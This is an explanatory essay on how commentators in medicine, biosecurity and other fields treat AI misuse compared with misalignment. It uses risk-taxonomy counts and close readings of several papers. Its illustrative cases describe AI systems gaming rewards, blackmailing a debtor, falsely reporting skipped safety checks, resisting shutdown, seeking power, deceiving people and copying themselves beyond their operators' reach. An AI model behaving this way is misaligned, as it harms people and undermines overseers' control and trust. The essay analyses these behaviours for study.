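# Misuse and misalignment in writing on AI danger from medicine, economics, law and security

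## What misuse and misalignment mean, and how often each is named

Some dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) come from people who use AI systems to do harm, which is usually called misuse. Others come from AI systems that act in ways their makers did not intend, which AI researchers call misalignment. The remedies differ, since checking who gets access to a system may stop someone planning a poisoning but does little about a system that malfunctions when careful people use it.

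For most of the 2010s, misalignment was a topic mainly for AI researchers and philosophers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) lists Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who argued early that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In May 2023 hundreds of experts signed an open letter that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Doctors, economists, lawyers and security analysts now publish their own warnings, mostly for readers in their own professions. Many of these warnings describe what people might do with AI and contain little or nothing about systems that escape human control. Whether this is a real pattern, and if so what explains it, depends partly on what counts as leaving out misalignment.

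### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that happens because a person or group uses an AI system to cause it or recklessly accepts it. For example, a fraudster clones a company director's voice, phones the accounts department and persuades a clerk to transfer money to him. The software does what he wants. Recklessness counts as misuse even when nobody intends harm, as when a company knows its chatbot coaches some users in self-harm but launches it anyway because a fix would take a month.

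Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its designers and users did not intend, or pursues its goals in ways they did not intend. In a standard example, which Hadshar retells, researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to race, but they rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent found that it could collect the most points by going round in a circle, crashing repeatedly and setting itself on fire. Researchers call this specification gaming, where a system satisfies the literal objective but not its intended purpose. Hadshar also describes a second route to misalignment, goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it later. For instance, if the exit is green in every training maze, the system may learn to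 head for green things.

Misalignment can also occur in ordinary systems. Hadshar counts as specification gaming a healthcare screening system, deployed in 2019, that was trained to predict the cost of patients' care. Black patients had unequal access to care, so less money was spent on treating them, and the system rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more underlying chronic illnesses. A medical journal would probably, and correctly, call this bias. But an author who traces the harm to the gap between the cost the system predicted and the need doctors cared about has also described a misaligned objective, even without using the word. A fair reading of outside-field commentary (articles on AI danger by people from other disciplines, written mainly for those disciplines) therefore has to go by what the author describes, not by vocabulary.

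Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. The racing agent was misaligned but fully under control, because OpenAI's researchers could close the program whenever they liked. A hospital would lose control of an agent that ran its computers if the agent copied itself to rented servers abroad and the copies kept working after the hospital shut down the original. Writers usually assume that misalignment would be the cause, but people can also lose control more slowly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the public guide to a large database of AI risks, has a separate entry for people who hand key decisions to AI systems and gradually lose the ability to shape their own lives.

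The argument from misalignment to extinction has several more steps, and it matters later which one a critic disputes. In Hadshar's version, some AI systems become capable enough to be an existential threat, some of these develop misaligned goals, some of the misaligned systems seek power to achieve their goals, and humanity permanently loses power over its own future as a result. A reader can accept the racing agent as a good example of misalignment and still think the argument moves from misalignment to power-seeking far too quickly.

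Governments have used much the same division. Hadshar reports that the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 focused on misuse, such as a bad actor using AI to help carry out a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. The two often overlap, although this division makes them look separate.

Suppose the owner of a debt-collection firm gives an AI agent the firm's email account and a list of debtors, and tells it to recover as much as it can by Friday. He also turns off human approval of each message, although the developer's manual warns against this. The agent guesses a debtor's password, finds evidence of an affair in his email and threatens to send it to his wife. The owner never asked for blackmail, and the developer had tried to prevent it. The case is misuse because the owner recklessly accepted the risk of something like this. It is also misalignment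 because the agent pursued the money in a way that neither of them intended. It becomes loss of control only if the owner tries to stop the agent and can't.

A lawyer writing up this case will probably begin with the owner's negligence, and an alignment researcher with the agent's choice of means. Both have the facts right, but they use different threat models, or accounts of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and to whom. An author who focuses on a reckless operator is still describing misalignment if any part of the harm depends on the system doing something that nobody asked it to do.

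### Four grades

An author can treat misalignment in roughly four ways, each with its own grade. *Absent* means the author does not name it, and *mentioned* means the author names it without analysing it. *Rejected* means the author argues against it, and *developed* means the author analyses it as a danger. Loss of control that starts with the AI system also counts as misalignment, whichever term the author uses.

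Here is an invented paragraph, in the style of an editorial for emergency physicians:

> Emergency departments should prepare for attacks that criminals plan with AI. A chatbot can help a poisoner choose a toxin that hospitals rarely test for, and criminals can use a forged voice to send ambulances to the wrong side of a city. Some computer scientists also fear that AI systems may one day escape human control. Hospitals should review their stocks of antidotes, and regulators should make AI companies test their products for dangerous chemical advice.

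This paragraph *mentions* misalignment. The third sentence attributes the concern to computer scientists, but the paragraph doesn't explain how a system might escape, and neither recommendation addresses that danger. The paragraph covers misuse in more detail, describing two kinds of attacker, a method for each, identifiable victims and a remedy.

Without its third sentence, the editorial would be graded *absent* for misalignment. The grade would be *rejected* if that sentence were followed by "No one has explained how a program could resist a hospital that simply cuts its power, and the fear draws money away from toxicology," because this is an argument, whatever its quality. A bare remark that such fears are far-fetched would leave the grade at *mentioned*. To reach *developed*, the editorial would need to describe something like a scheduling system whose makers reward it for short waiting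 times, and which learns to discharge the sickest patients early and record their return visits as new cases. A text that describes the danger at length in order to refute it is still graded *rejected*.

The grades describe how each text treats misuse and misalignment and don't judge its merit. An editorial about antidotes, for example, may be right to discuss only antidotes. A grade of *absent* also doesn't show what the author believes, since the omission could come from disciplinary habit, skepticism, communication strategy, an editor's cuts or a narrow question.

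### A count of 65 risk taxonomies

The best available count of how common the gap is comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database compiled from other people's taxonomies, which are lists that sort AI risks into categories. A team centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland built the database, and its April 2025 version covers 65 such documents.

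On 4 April 2024, the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for texts that combined words for AI with words such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and "risk" or "harm". With later searches through citations and suggestions from experts, this produced 17,288 distinct records. Two reviewers screened them using software that learns from each decision and puts the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after 7,945 records, when they were no longer finding relevant ones, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By March 2025, experts had recommended another 44, of which the team accepted 22.

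The team extracted 1,612 risks from these documents, keeping the original terms as far as possible, and sorted them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. One person coded each risk and consulted the others where it seemed necessary. A risk that fitted several subdomains went into the most relevant one. Two of the 65 documents contained nothing the coders could use, so the percentages are based on the other 63.

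The domain of malicious actors and misuse appears in 71% of the documents, and its subdomain covering cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appears in 57%. The subdomain closest to misalignment is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", and 48% of the documents include at least one risk from it.

These categories roughly follow the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Coders attributed 76% of the risks under cyberattacks and weapons to a human decision, but 15% to AI systems. They attributed 72% of the risks under AI's own goals to the AI system. The misuse domain is narrower than the definition above, because it concerns malicious people and most recklessness falls under other categories.

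Of the 63 documents, 45 (71%) cover misuse and 30 (48%) cover AI's own goals, so at least 15 cover misuse but not AI's own goals. That comparison is a little unfair, because misuse is a domain with three subdomains, and a document counts if it covers any of them, while AI's own goals are a single subdomain. If we compare single subdomains, 36 documents cover cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm and 30 cover AI's own goals, which lowers the minimum from 15 to 6. Comparing whole domains reverses the order, since 75% of documents cover "AI system safety, failures and limitations", the domain that includes AI's own goals. But much of the safety domain concerns unreliable systems, which is a different worry.

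Slattery and colleagues print a table of which document covers which subdomain. Counting its rows gives the following actual numbers in place of these minimums.

| Kind of misuse | Documents with both this and AI's own goals | This only | AI's own goals only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misuse by malicious actors | 23 | 22 | 7 | 11 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 20 | 16 | 10 | 17 |

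Of the 63 documents, 22 cover misuse but not AI's own goals, and only 7 do the reverse. The gap exists even among authors who set out to list the risks of AI.

In the table, 23 of the 45 documents that cover misuse (51%) also cover AI's own goals, compared with 7 of the 18 that do not cover misuse (39%). With numbers this small the difference could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if attention to misuse crowded out misalignment. Counting individual risks instead of documents also reverses the order. AI's own goals make up 7% of all the risks in the database, compared with 5% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Fewer documents cover AI's own goals than misuse, but those that do tend to split the subject into more entries.

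Some documents have an obvious reason to name only misuse or only misalignment. Those that name AI's own goals but not misuse include a survey of research on AI alignment and a review of safety research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Another article names misuse but not misalignment, which is not very informative because its stated subject is the nefarious applications of generative AI.

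Some of the other misuse-only documents are more surprising because insiders wrote them. One is a 2023 taxonomy by Andrew Critch and Russell himself, and another is a 2023 paper on testing AI models for extreme risks, led by Google DeepMind with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic. The DeepMind paper is in this group partly because of how it was coded. Its entries on AI systems went into a neighbouring subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which by definition covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failure. Counting that subdomain as misalignment too would make little difference, adding two documents to the 30 and removing one from the 22 with misuse only. An empty cell in the table is weak evidence about any particular author, especially when one person made the decision and each risk could go into only one category.

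There are few newer figures. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more documents in December 2025 but gave no new percentages. At least one of them, a risk management framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, treats misuse and loss of control as separate major types of risk. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the project, raises the totals to 74 documents and 1,725 risks. Its main text gives updated shares for a few categories, such as 7% of documents for risks from several AI systems interacting, but none for misuse or for AI's own goals.

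If the earlier coding stands and again only two documents are unusable, the percentages are now out of 72 documents. Depending on the nine new documents, the share that names misuse could be anywhere from 63% to 75%, and the share that names AI's own goals anywhere from 42% to 54%. The share that names misuse alone would be at least 31%, from the 22 documents already counted.

### From taxonomies to commentary

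A taxonomy is supposed to be complete, and reviewers can fault it for a missing category, while a commentary covers one danger. Even the taxonomies fall well short of completeness, with a median of 8 subdomains out of 24, so the share of commentaries that leave out misalignment may well be higher than any share in the table. This is only a guess, because Slattery and colleagues excluded commentaries and editorials from their search, along with texts confined to one sector. Pilot searches had suggested that such texts would add a great many results to screen and few relevant ones, so excluding them was sensible for their purpose. A physician's editorial on AI in hospitals was therefore ineligible on both grounds.

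The count also does not distinguish between the four grades. A taxonomy with one line on misaligned goals gets the same mark as one with a chapter on them. An author who argues that misaligned AI is a fantasy presumably would not list it as a risk, so *rejected* and *absent* look identical in the data.

The most important limitation here is that the figures don't separate writers in AI from those in medicine, economics, law and security. Slattery and colleagues recorded each corresponding author's country and type of employer, so an economist and a computer scientist at the same university would look the same. Universities employed 35 of the corresponding authors, industry 15, and governments, international bodies and non-governmental organisations the other 15.

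No one seems to have published a count by discipline. The closest study is by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which used a language model to rate laws, standards and other governance texts against the same list of subdomains. The texts came from an archive maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The five most widely covered subdomains were security flaws in AI systems, governance failures, unreliability, privacy and lack of transparency; misuse and AI's own goals were not among them. By April 2026 the project covered more than 1,000 documents and sorted them by risk, actor and industry sector, but not by academic discipline. Legislators are also a different group from the people who write for medical or economics journals.

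Without a proper survey, we can only read individual texts closely. We chose the seven cases below, from medicine, economics, law and security, for variety. They are not a representative sample, so if an economist in one of them leaves out misalignment, that is no evidence of how often economists do.

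## Two public health articles that include loss of control

Some doctors who warn about AI also write about loss of control. Federspiel, Mitchell and colleagues covered it in a separate part of *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (*BMJ Global Health*, 2023), after three parts on misuse. Richard Armitage, a general practitioner in Nottingham, gave misuse and misalignment about equal space in *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (*Journal of Evaluation in Clinical Practice*, 2025). He also complained that medical journals had published very little on the dangers of AGI.

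### Three threats from narrow AI and one from AGI

Federspiel and colleagues, five doctors and health policy experts, first mention harm inside hospitals. In one example, an AI-driven pulse oximeter, a device that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, gave readings that were too high for people with darker skin, so their low oxygen went undertreated. The authors then turn to society as a whole and sort the dangers by the kind of AI involved. They describe three ways people can threaten health by misusing narrow AI, which can do only a limited range of tasks.

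The first danger is manipulation and surveillance. AI can rapidly sort huge sets of personal data, including camera images, and whoever has the results can use them to influence voters or watch citizens. The article cites elections in Kenya in 2013 and 2017, the United States in 2016 and France in 2017. It also cites China's Social Credit System, which combines facial recognition with records of people's finances, movements, police history and relationships, and at least 75 other countries that are expanding AI surveillance. These cases are real, but the link to health is indirect, because manipulation harms people's health by damaging trust or setting groups against each other.

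The second threat is weapons that find, select and attack people without human supervision. The article relies here on a scenario in which someone packs a million small drones with explosives and cameras into a shipping container and programs them to kill. This is misuse because the drones do what their owner wants, though it may sound like loss of control.

The third threat is job losses, with projections ranging from tens to hundreds of millions of jobs over a decade. The medical evidence is strongest here. A passage that the news site Common Dreams quoted at length links unemployment to harmful drinking, drug use, depression and a higher risk of suicide. But "misuse" seems the wrong word for most of this, because a firm that replaces its clerks with software usually just wants to spend less on paperwork, and much of the harm depends on how society treats people without work.

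Federspiel and colleagues discuss AGI last, and their argument about it is more theoretical. A system that can rewrite its own code might learn to bypass its makers' constraints and develop its own purposes. It could then harm people, deliberately or by accident, by attacking them, disrupting the systems they depend on or using up their resources. Its reach would be very wide if people had connected it to vehicles, robots, weapons and the internet. Unlike Hadshar, Federspiel and colleagues also allow for a system that does enormous damage without seeking power or meaning any harm, because it consumes something people need.

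The evidence on AGI is mostly opinion. The authors cite a survey of AI specialists in which 18% thought that AGI would be an existential catastrophe. They cite nothing comparable to the Kenyan elections or the research on unemployment, since AGI did not exist in 2023. AGI also gets less space than misuse. The abstract has 38 words on the three misuse threats and 19 on AGI.

The article recommends regulating AI in general and banning certain types and uses. It goes furthest on self-improving AGI, recommending a moratorium on development until regulation is in place. It bases this advice on the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that we should not wait for proof before acting against a danger that may be severe and irreversible. Under that principle, a strong remedy is consistent with thin evidence, although a skeptic could reply that the principle requires a plausible danger to start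 from and that a survey doesn't establish one.

One of the authors, David McCoy of the United Nations University, gave a different reason for the moratorium. He said existing safeguards did not adequately reduce the risk of "catastrophic social and societal harm", according to Advisory Board (2023), a news and research source for health care managers. That reason would apply just as well to surveillance and unemployment, so the authors may have agreed on a pause with different dangers in mind.

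Misalignment is *developed* in this article. Federspiel and colleagues describe how a system might stop serving its makers' purposes, what could follow and what governments should do about it. The analysis is short and doesn't explain why a system's new purposes would be likely, rather than just able, to conflict with ours. A stricter scale might have a grade between *mentioned* and *developed* for cases like this.

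### What the press release and news reports kept

BMJ Group's press release, *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, opens with a call for a moratorium on AI research in general, much more than the authors asked for. After its introduction, about 385 words cover the three misuse threats and about 110 cover AGI.

The Irish Times' *AI poses risk to health of millions and could cause social division* (2023), a reprint of a Guardian story, is a little more balanced, with about 190 words on the misuse threats and 70 on AGI. Its first sentence mentions an existential threat and correctly limits the proposed halt to AGI, but its headline mentions neither. Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023) mentions the existential threat in both its headline and first sentence, but the only dangers it attributes to the authors are surveillance, weapons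 and job losses. It never mentions AGI, so readers can't tell which of the three is supposed to be the existential threat.

The Daily Mail's *AI is an existential threat to humanity* introduced surveillance, autonomous weapons and unemployment as "three ways in which the tech could wipe out humans". Further down, it says that the authors' gravest warnings concern AGI, and it quotes their argument about AGI more fully than most other outlets did. Firstpost's *Threat To Humanity* similarly has a headline about AI as a weapon of mass destruction and later identifies AGI as the worst danger. A trade publication, Becker's Hospital Review, did better in *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ*, which put the moratorium on AGI near the top and described it accurately.

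Autonomous weapons caused confusion too. The Daily Mail compared them to the robots of the *Terminator* films, and Connected to India's *Artificial Intelligence is a serious threat to human existence* introduced them as machines "with a mind of their own". The authors had described drones that somebody programs to kill. Both reports made a danger from people's choices look like a rebellion by machines, and gave less attention to the authors' account of how an AI system might escape control.

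Someone who knew the article only from Axios would have graded misalignment *absent*. This suggests one way the gap could look wider than it is, since far more people read news reports than read *BMJ Global Health*. This would be a form of editorial filtering done by journalists after publication, rather than by a journal.

### Armitage's table

Armitage describes six ways AI already helps medicine, then the harm it already does, and then AGI. He expects AGI to put many people out of work, which would damage their health, and he classes this as neither misuse nor misalignment. He also thinks AGI would probably not stay at a human level for long, because it could improve its own code and become a superintelligence, which would be far more capable than the smartest people and hard to predict.

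He then divides the remaining dangers into AGI misuse and misaligned AGI, with about 155 words on the first and 170 on the second. A table sets out the health consequences of each. In condensed form:

| Threat | Specific risk | What Armitage lists as the effect on public health |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: cyberattacks | Attackers alter patient records or interfere with monitors | Crippled health systems, less safe care |
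| Misuse: disinformation | Campaigns spread false health information | Lost trust, people who ignore health advice |
| Misuse: weapons | AGI helps people get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Mass casualties, new engineered pathogens |
| Misalignment: alignment problem | AGI pursues its goals in harmful ways | Forced sterilisation or universal quarantine |
| Misalignment: control problem | People lose control of AGI | AGI that seeks power, resists shutdown and deceives people |
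| Misalignment: existential risk | Superintelligence behaves unpredictably | Human extinction |

The examples in the fourth row work like the boat race in the previous section. An AGI told to improve maternal health sterilises women by force, because women who never become pregnant can't die in childbirth. An AGI told to control infectious disease confines everyone to their homes. These are good examples for doctors, who know the difference between a target and the health it is supposed to measure. But an AGI could only do such things if it had a government's powers of enforcement, and Armitage doesn't say how it would get them.

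In the fifth row, on loss of control, Armitage fills the column for effects on public health with things the AGI would do, such as resisting shutdown, and lists no illness, injury or failed service. The other rows all name harms to health, including extinction and consequences of misuse that hospital staff would recognise. His text comes slightly closer to naming a health effect of loss of control, because it mentions AGI taking over energy grids, which hospitals depend on.

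Two of the present-day harms in the article are arguably misalignment as well. One is the screening system, discussed in the previous section, that predicted the cost of care. Armitage describes the mismatch exactly, but calls it algorithmic bias. The other is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. He traces this to the way developers train the models, and imagines a chatbot that praises a patient's plan to stop taking antipsychotic drugs, which no designer wants and which involves no attacker. Armitage could have used either case as a small, existing example of the alignment problem he describes, but he discusses both earlier in the article and reserves the term "alignment problem" for AGI.

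Misalignment is clearly *developed* here. Armitage explains that a system might resist being shut down because seeking power and avoiding interference help with almost any goal. He also explains how it could appear aligned in training and act differently afterwards. Federspiel and colleagues say less about both points.

### How little medical journals have published

Armitage complained that "very little has been written in the medical literature" about the threats of AGI to public health and human survival. Four months earlier, he had published a shorter version, *Artificial general intelligence* (Armitage, 2025), on the website of a journal for general practitioners. There he made the stronger claim that doctors and public health professionals had paid the subject "almost no regard". That was too strong, because Federspiel and colleagues had published their article two years before. Their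 article is not among his 22 references.

A search of recent medical journals mostly supports the milder version. In *Global health in the age of AI* (*PLOS Global Public Health*), Faerron Guzmán (2024) warns that AI with goals unlike ours could disrupt supply chains, essential utilities and the systems around nuclear weapons. He proposes a global treaty and says that, without effective action, AI might "escape our control". But these warnings about misalignment take up only two sentences of an article mainly about inequality, and the treaty's provisions concern autonomous weapons, surveillance, fairness and transparency.

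The philosopher Émile Torres discussed extinction through superintelligence in a bioethics journal in 2025. *Extinction of the human species*, a review from March 2025, covers several possible causes and identifies loss of control over AGI as the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction. It is doubtful whether the review counts as medical writing, because the US National Library of Medicine's online archive, where it appears, also holds articles from outside medicine. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* came out in November 2025, two months after Armitage's article, and makes alignment its main subject, but one such article doesn't amount to a trend.

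Medical authors more often mention extinction and then move on to other subjects. *Revolutionizing antimicrobial stewardship, infection prevention, and public health with artificial intelligence*, from December 2023, quotes the open letter on extinction as a summary of AI's "imminent public health threat" and then discusses profit motives, burnout among health workers and biased data. *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine*, from 2025, opens with the same letter and then turns to European regulation and clinical uses. Davis (2023), in *UK AI Safety Summit will Impact Global Health*, notes that the summit would focus on existential threats and then asks health experts to press for AI governance based on human rights. These papers don't dispute the risk of misalignment, though some medical ethicists go further and call talk of extinction a distraction.

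Medical researchers can now test misuse. In *Simulated misuse of large language models and clinical credit systems* (2024), researchers simulated how authorities might use language models and patient data to reward or punish people, much as Federspiel and colleagues had feared. This is easier than testing a future AGI, but not obviously easier than testing whether a chatbot encourages patients to stop their medication, so the lack of experiments can't fully explain why misalignment gets less attention.

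The best support for Armitage's complaint comes from *Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025), a special issue on human extinction that the *AMA Journal of Ethics* published the month before his article. It has separate articles on nuclear war, infectious disease and environmental threats, but none with AI in the title. The opening editorial, Kellis (2025), covers two centuries of ideas about extinction and mentions AI only in the title of a reference.

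Kellis distrusts many of the people who made AI a leading topic in the study of existential risk. He writes that longtermism, a philosophy concerned with humanity's long-term potential, and the wider field of existential risk studies dominate debate about extinction because wealthy technologists support them. He also accuses some scholars in the field of doing work that increases inequality and encourages eugenics, and he concludes that health care should oppose these harms. He doesn't argue that AI will stay under control or explain why the journal issue has no article on loss of control. But a doctor who shares his view of the field might well avoid its best-known worry because of who raises it, without examining the argument.

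### The precedent of the campaign against nuclear war

Kellis, Armitage and the 2023 authors all draw on International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a federation of doctors' groups that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Its members explained what a nuclear war would do to people's health, campaigned for disarmament and worked together across the Cold War divide. Kellis credits their advocacy with helping to halt the arms race.

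In 1991, as the Cold War was ending, an article in the *BMJ* discussed what IPPNW should do next. According to Kellis, the proposal was that it should take on anything that compromised "global security". AI would fit that description, and two of the 2023 article's five authors held senior positions in IPPNW: Ruth Mitchell chaired its board and Carlos Umaña was its co-president. The IPPNW connection probably helps to explain the article's attention to weapons, its warning about an arms race and its call to stop a technology before anyone has built it. Doctors had been campaigning against autonomous weapons since at least 2019, so the discussion of weapons had a ready audience.

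The organisation's background may also explain why these authors were willing to write about AGI. Most doctors rarely deal with dangers that have never happened, but people who had spent years trying to prevent a nuclear war were used to doing so. With only one such article, though, we can't tell whether the background mattered or the organisation just happened to have two officers interested in AI.

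Armitage proposes a coalition of health professionals that would study and publicise the health effects of AI as rigorously as IPPNW did those of nuclear weapons. AI researchers would keep working on alignment and control, while doctors would "translate these abstract risks into concrete health impacts" that mean something to politicians and the public. He adds that the public trusts doctors and that they have experience in communicating risk.

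Armitage openly recommends describing a danger in the terms most likely to persuade, which is direct evidence of deliberate framing. He added the recommendation between May and September, since the earlier version cites IPPNW but includes neither a coalition nor a plan for translating risks. The recommendation doesn't show that authors leave out misalignment for strategic reasons, because Armitage names and explains misalignment, gives it half of his table, and advises saying more about it in medical language.

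His own plan shows how misalignment could still be left out. He suggests three subjects for the coalition's research: the effect of automation on mental health, the risk that AGI makes biological threats worse, and the effect of AI-driven misinformation on health behaviour. All three are worth studying, but loss of control isn't among them. The first is about jobs, the third is mainly about misuse, and the second could involve either danger but appears in his table only as misuse. Doctors in the 1980s could study the survivors of Hiroshima and estimate how many burns patients a city's hospitals could treat, but nobody has comparable records for an AI system that resists being shut down. Some of the translation would still be possible. For instance, a hospital could measure how long its wards would take to return to paper records if staff had to disconnect every AI system at once, and how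 many patients would be harmed in the meantime.

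## A paper on AI and biological threats that cites rogue AI and then drops it

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous organisms. People who write about AI from that field mostly worry that it will help someone make a biological weapon. De Lima, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats*, began with a wider set of dangers, citing two well-known warnings about AI systems that escape human control. By the end of the paper, they discussed only the danger from people.

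The six authors work in Brazil, and their affiliations include tropical medicine, pathology and a volunteer group that studies catastrophic risks from AI. They published the paper in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, so an editor had no obvious reason to cut rogue AI as too unfamiliar to its readers.

### Where rogue AI disappears

De Lima and colleagues start with Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which they cite through a short review. They repeat his estimate that humanity faces about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe, and they list misaligned AI among the causes, next to climate change and engineered pandemics. They leave out that Ord put the risk from misaligned AI at one in ten over the next century, more than all the other causes combined.

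After several paragraphs on how AI could help people misuse biology, they summarise a paper from the Center for AI Safety, which works on large-scale risks from AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the dangers into four categories. Malicious use is when people deliberately cause harm with AI. In an AI race, competition pushes companies and governments to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them. Organizational risks are accidents and leaks at the organisations that develop or deploy AI, and rogue AIs are systems that people can't control.

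De Lima and colleagues write two sentences about rogue AI, 26 words in all, which mention loss of control, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. The next paragraph is about engineered pathogens, and the paper doesn't mention rogue AI again. Its grade for misalignment is therefore *mentioned*.

The paper's only table comes from the volunteer group, whose remit explicitly includes AGI. It lists six emerging risks:

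- criminals who spread genetically modified organisms
- tiny programmed robots that attack the body
- pathogens that damage human DNA
- microorganisms that attack crops or water supplies
- viruses that control people's behaviour
- weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups

A separate column describes how AI could make each one worse, for example by analysing genetic data or finding weak points in infrastructure. Some rows don't name an attacker, but none describes an AI system acting on its own goals.

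The table includes only malicious use. It omits the AI race and organizational risks as well as rogue AI. If the authors had objected to rogue AI in particular, we would expect them to have kept the other two.

### What the recommendations cover

Near the end, de Lima and colleagues give six recommendations in one sentence and credit them to Hendrycks and colleagues. The Center for AI Safety's web summary of the Hendrycks paper groups its proposals by category, which shows where each recommendation comes from. Better biosecurity and liability for developers are listed under malicious use, safety regulation and public control of AI under the AI race, and audits under organizational risks.

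The last recommendation, to restrict AI in high-risk settings until developers have proved it safe, comes from what Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about rogue AIs. They didn't want AI systems to pursue open-ended goals in the real world, such as making as much money as possible, until research had shown that this was safe. They also wanted to keep AI out of critical infrastructure and other places where shutting it down would be extremely costly. De Lima and colleagues repeated the restriction without giving these reasons, and in a paper about biological weapons, most readers will probably take "high-risk environments" to mean laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

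De Lima and colleagues leave out the other proposals on rogue AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted an international off-switch for AI systems, liability for cloud companies so that they would stop rogue systems from running on their computers, and research into how to make AI systems honest and understandable. They argued that controlling AI needs a greater share of technical work than dealing with the other dangers does. De Lima and colleagues call for regulation, ethics and international cooperation, but not for research on control.

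This is only one sentence, though, and some of its omissions may just be the result of hasty summarising. It also leaves out the proposal to limit access to the most dangerous AI models, which is arguably the proposal most relevant to biological weapons.

### Why the authors might have dropped it

The authors knew of the idea of rogue AI, since they describe it, but they may not have known the argument behind it well. They cite Ord second-hand, and their account of the four categories is closer to the wording of the Center for AI Safety's web summary than to that of the paper they cite.

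Skepticism doesn't explain the omission well either, because they never dispute the danger. They also didn't require strong evidence to include a risk, since the table has the tiny robots and the behaviour-controlling viruses even though they class both as hypothetical, with a low probability at present. They could have included an AI system that escapes human control on the same terms.

The simplest explanation is that the paper is about biological threats, and most writing about misalignment is not. But some misalignment would be a biological threat. Suppose a vaccine company lets an AI agent run an automated laboratory and tells it to produce as many doses as possible. Safety checks slow the agent down, so it records them as complete without doing them, and the company ships a contaminated batch. Nobody attacked anyone, but this clearly belongs in a paper on AI, biology and public health.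 The paper's scope therefore explains why it doesn't discuss misalignment at length, but not why its table leaves misalignment out entirely.

Another possible reason is that biosecurity already has institutions and tools for dealing with malicious people. De Lima and colleagues recommend more transparency under the treaty that bans biological weapons, better ways to identify where an outbreak came from, and clear accountability for violators. They also describe software that uses an engineered organism's DNA to identify the laboratory that made it, with over 70% accuracy. These measures work by catching people or deterring them. They would do much less about an AI system with goals of its own, though they might help investigators trace an organism's origin afterwards.

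Scope and institutions together seem to me the most likely explanation considered here, but they are hard to separate because a field's institutions help decide what counts as its subject.

### Dual use in the papers of 2025 and 2026

Software that helps design a vaccine might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a 2025 review, applies the term "dual-use" to innovations that are meant to do good but may also enable harm. It also sets AI within the history of biological weapons.

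The idea leads naturally to questions about who has the technology, what they want it for, and whether someone should check them first. It clearly covers attackers, but it has no obvious place for a well-meaning user whose AI system does something nobody asked for. Biosecurity specialists also consider accidents. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) begins by naming laboratory accidents and misuse as two ways that research on dangerous pathogens could harm the public. The case of the vaccine company's agent would probably count as an accident, so the field could cover misalignment with little change.

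*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) shows how closely the field's plans for AI follow its existing rules. Many institutions and funders already review risky laboratory work before it begins, and the paper proposes similar reviews for AI models trained on biological data. A review would start if developers could reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous capability or planned to train it on sensitive data about pathogens. The paper cites an analysis of more than 1,100 biological models that found fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse.

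The absence of misalignment from the paper is easy to defend, because a model that only predicts how a mutation will change a protein doesn't make plans or take actions, so there is little for it to be misaligned about. The paper also points out that developers usually know in advance what such a model is for, whereas some dangerous abilities of general-purpose AI emerge unintentionally.

*Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (Aveggio, Carter and colleagues, 2026) also gets the grade *absent*. A search for "align" would find the paper, but the word in its title refers to making scientific progress and security support each other. In the paper's short history of the field, concern spreads from governments' weapons programmes to terrorists and laboratory accidents, and AI then increases the number of people who could design something dangerous.

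The omission is harder to defend once AI systems run experiments. Wang, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics*, sort biological AI into five levels. At the lowest level, a model makes simple predictions about proteins. At the highest, AI designs new proteins, robots make and test them, and the results improve the next round of designs, with minimal human oversight. The authors rate the risk at this level "extremely high" and report that such systems already existed in 2025.

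They are right to worry about the lack of oversight, but they mostly treat it as a problem of misuse, in which a malicious person could improve a harmful design very quickly with few chances for anyone else to notice. They don't discuss what the system might do wrong by itself. They come closest in a passage on safeguards, where they suggest training a protein model with a second model that scores its designs for harmfulness. They warn that this could lead to reward hacking (also called specification gaming), where the protein model learns to produce designs that score well but are still dangerous. This one remark is just enough for a rating of *mentioned*.

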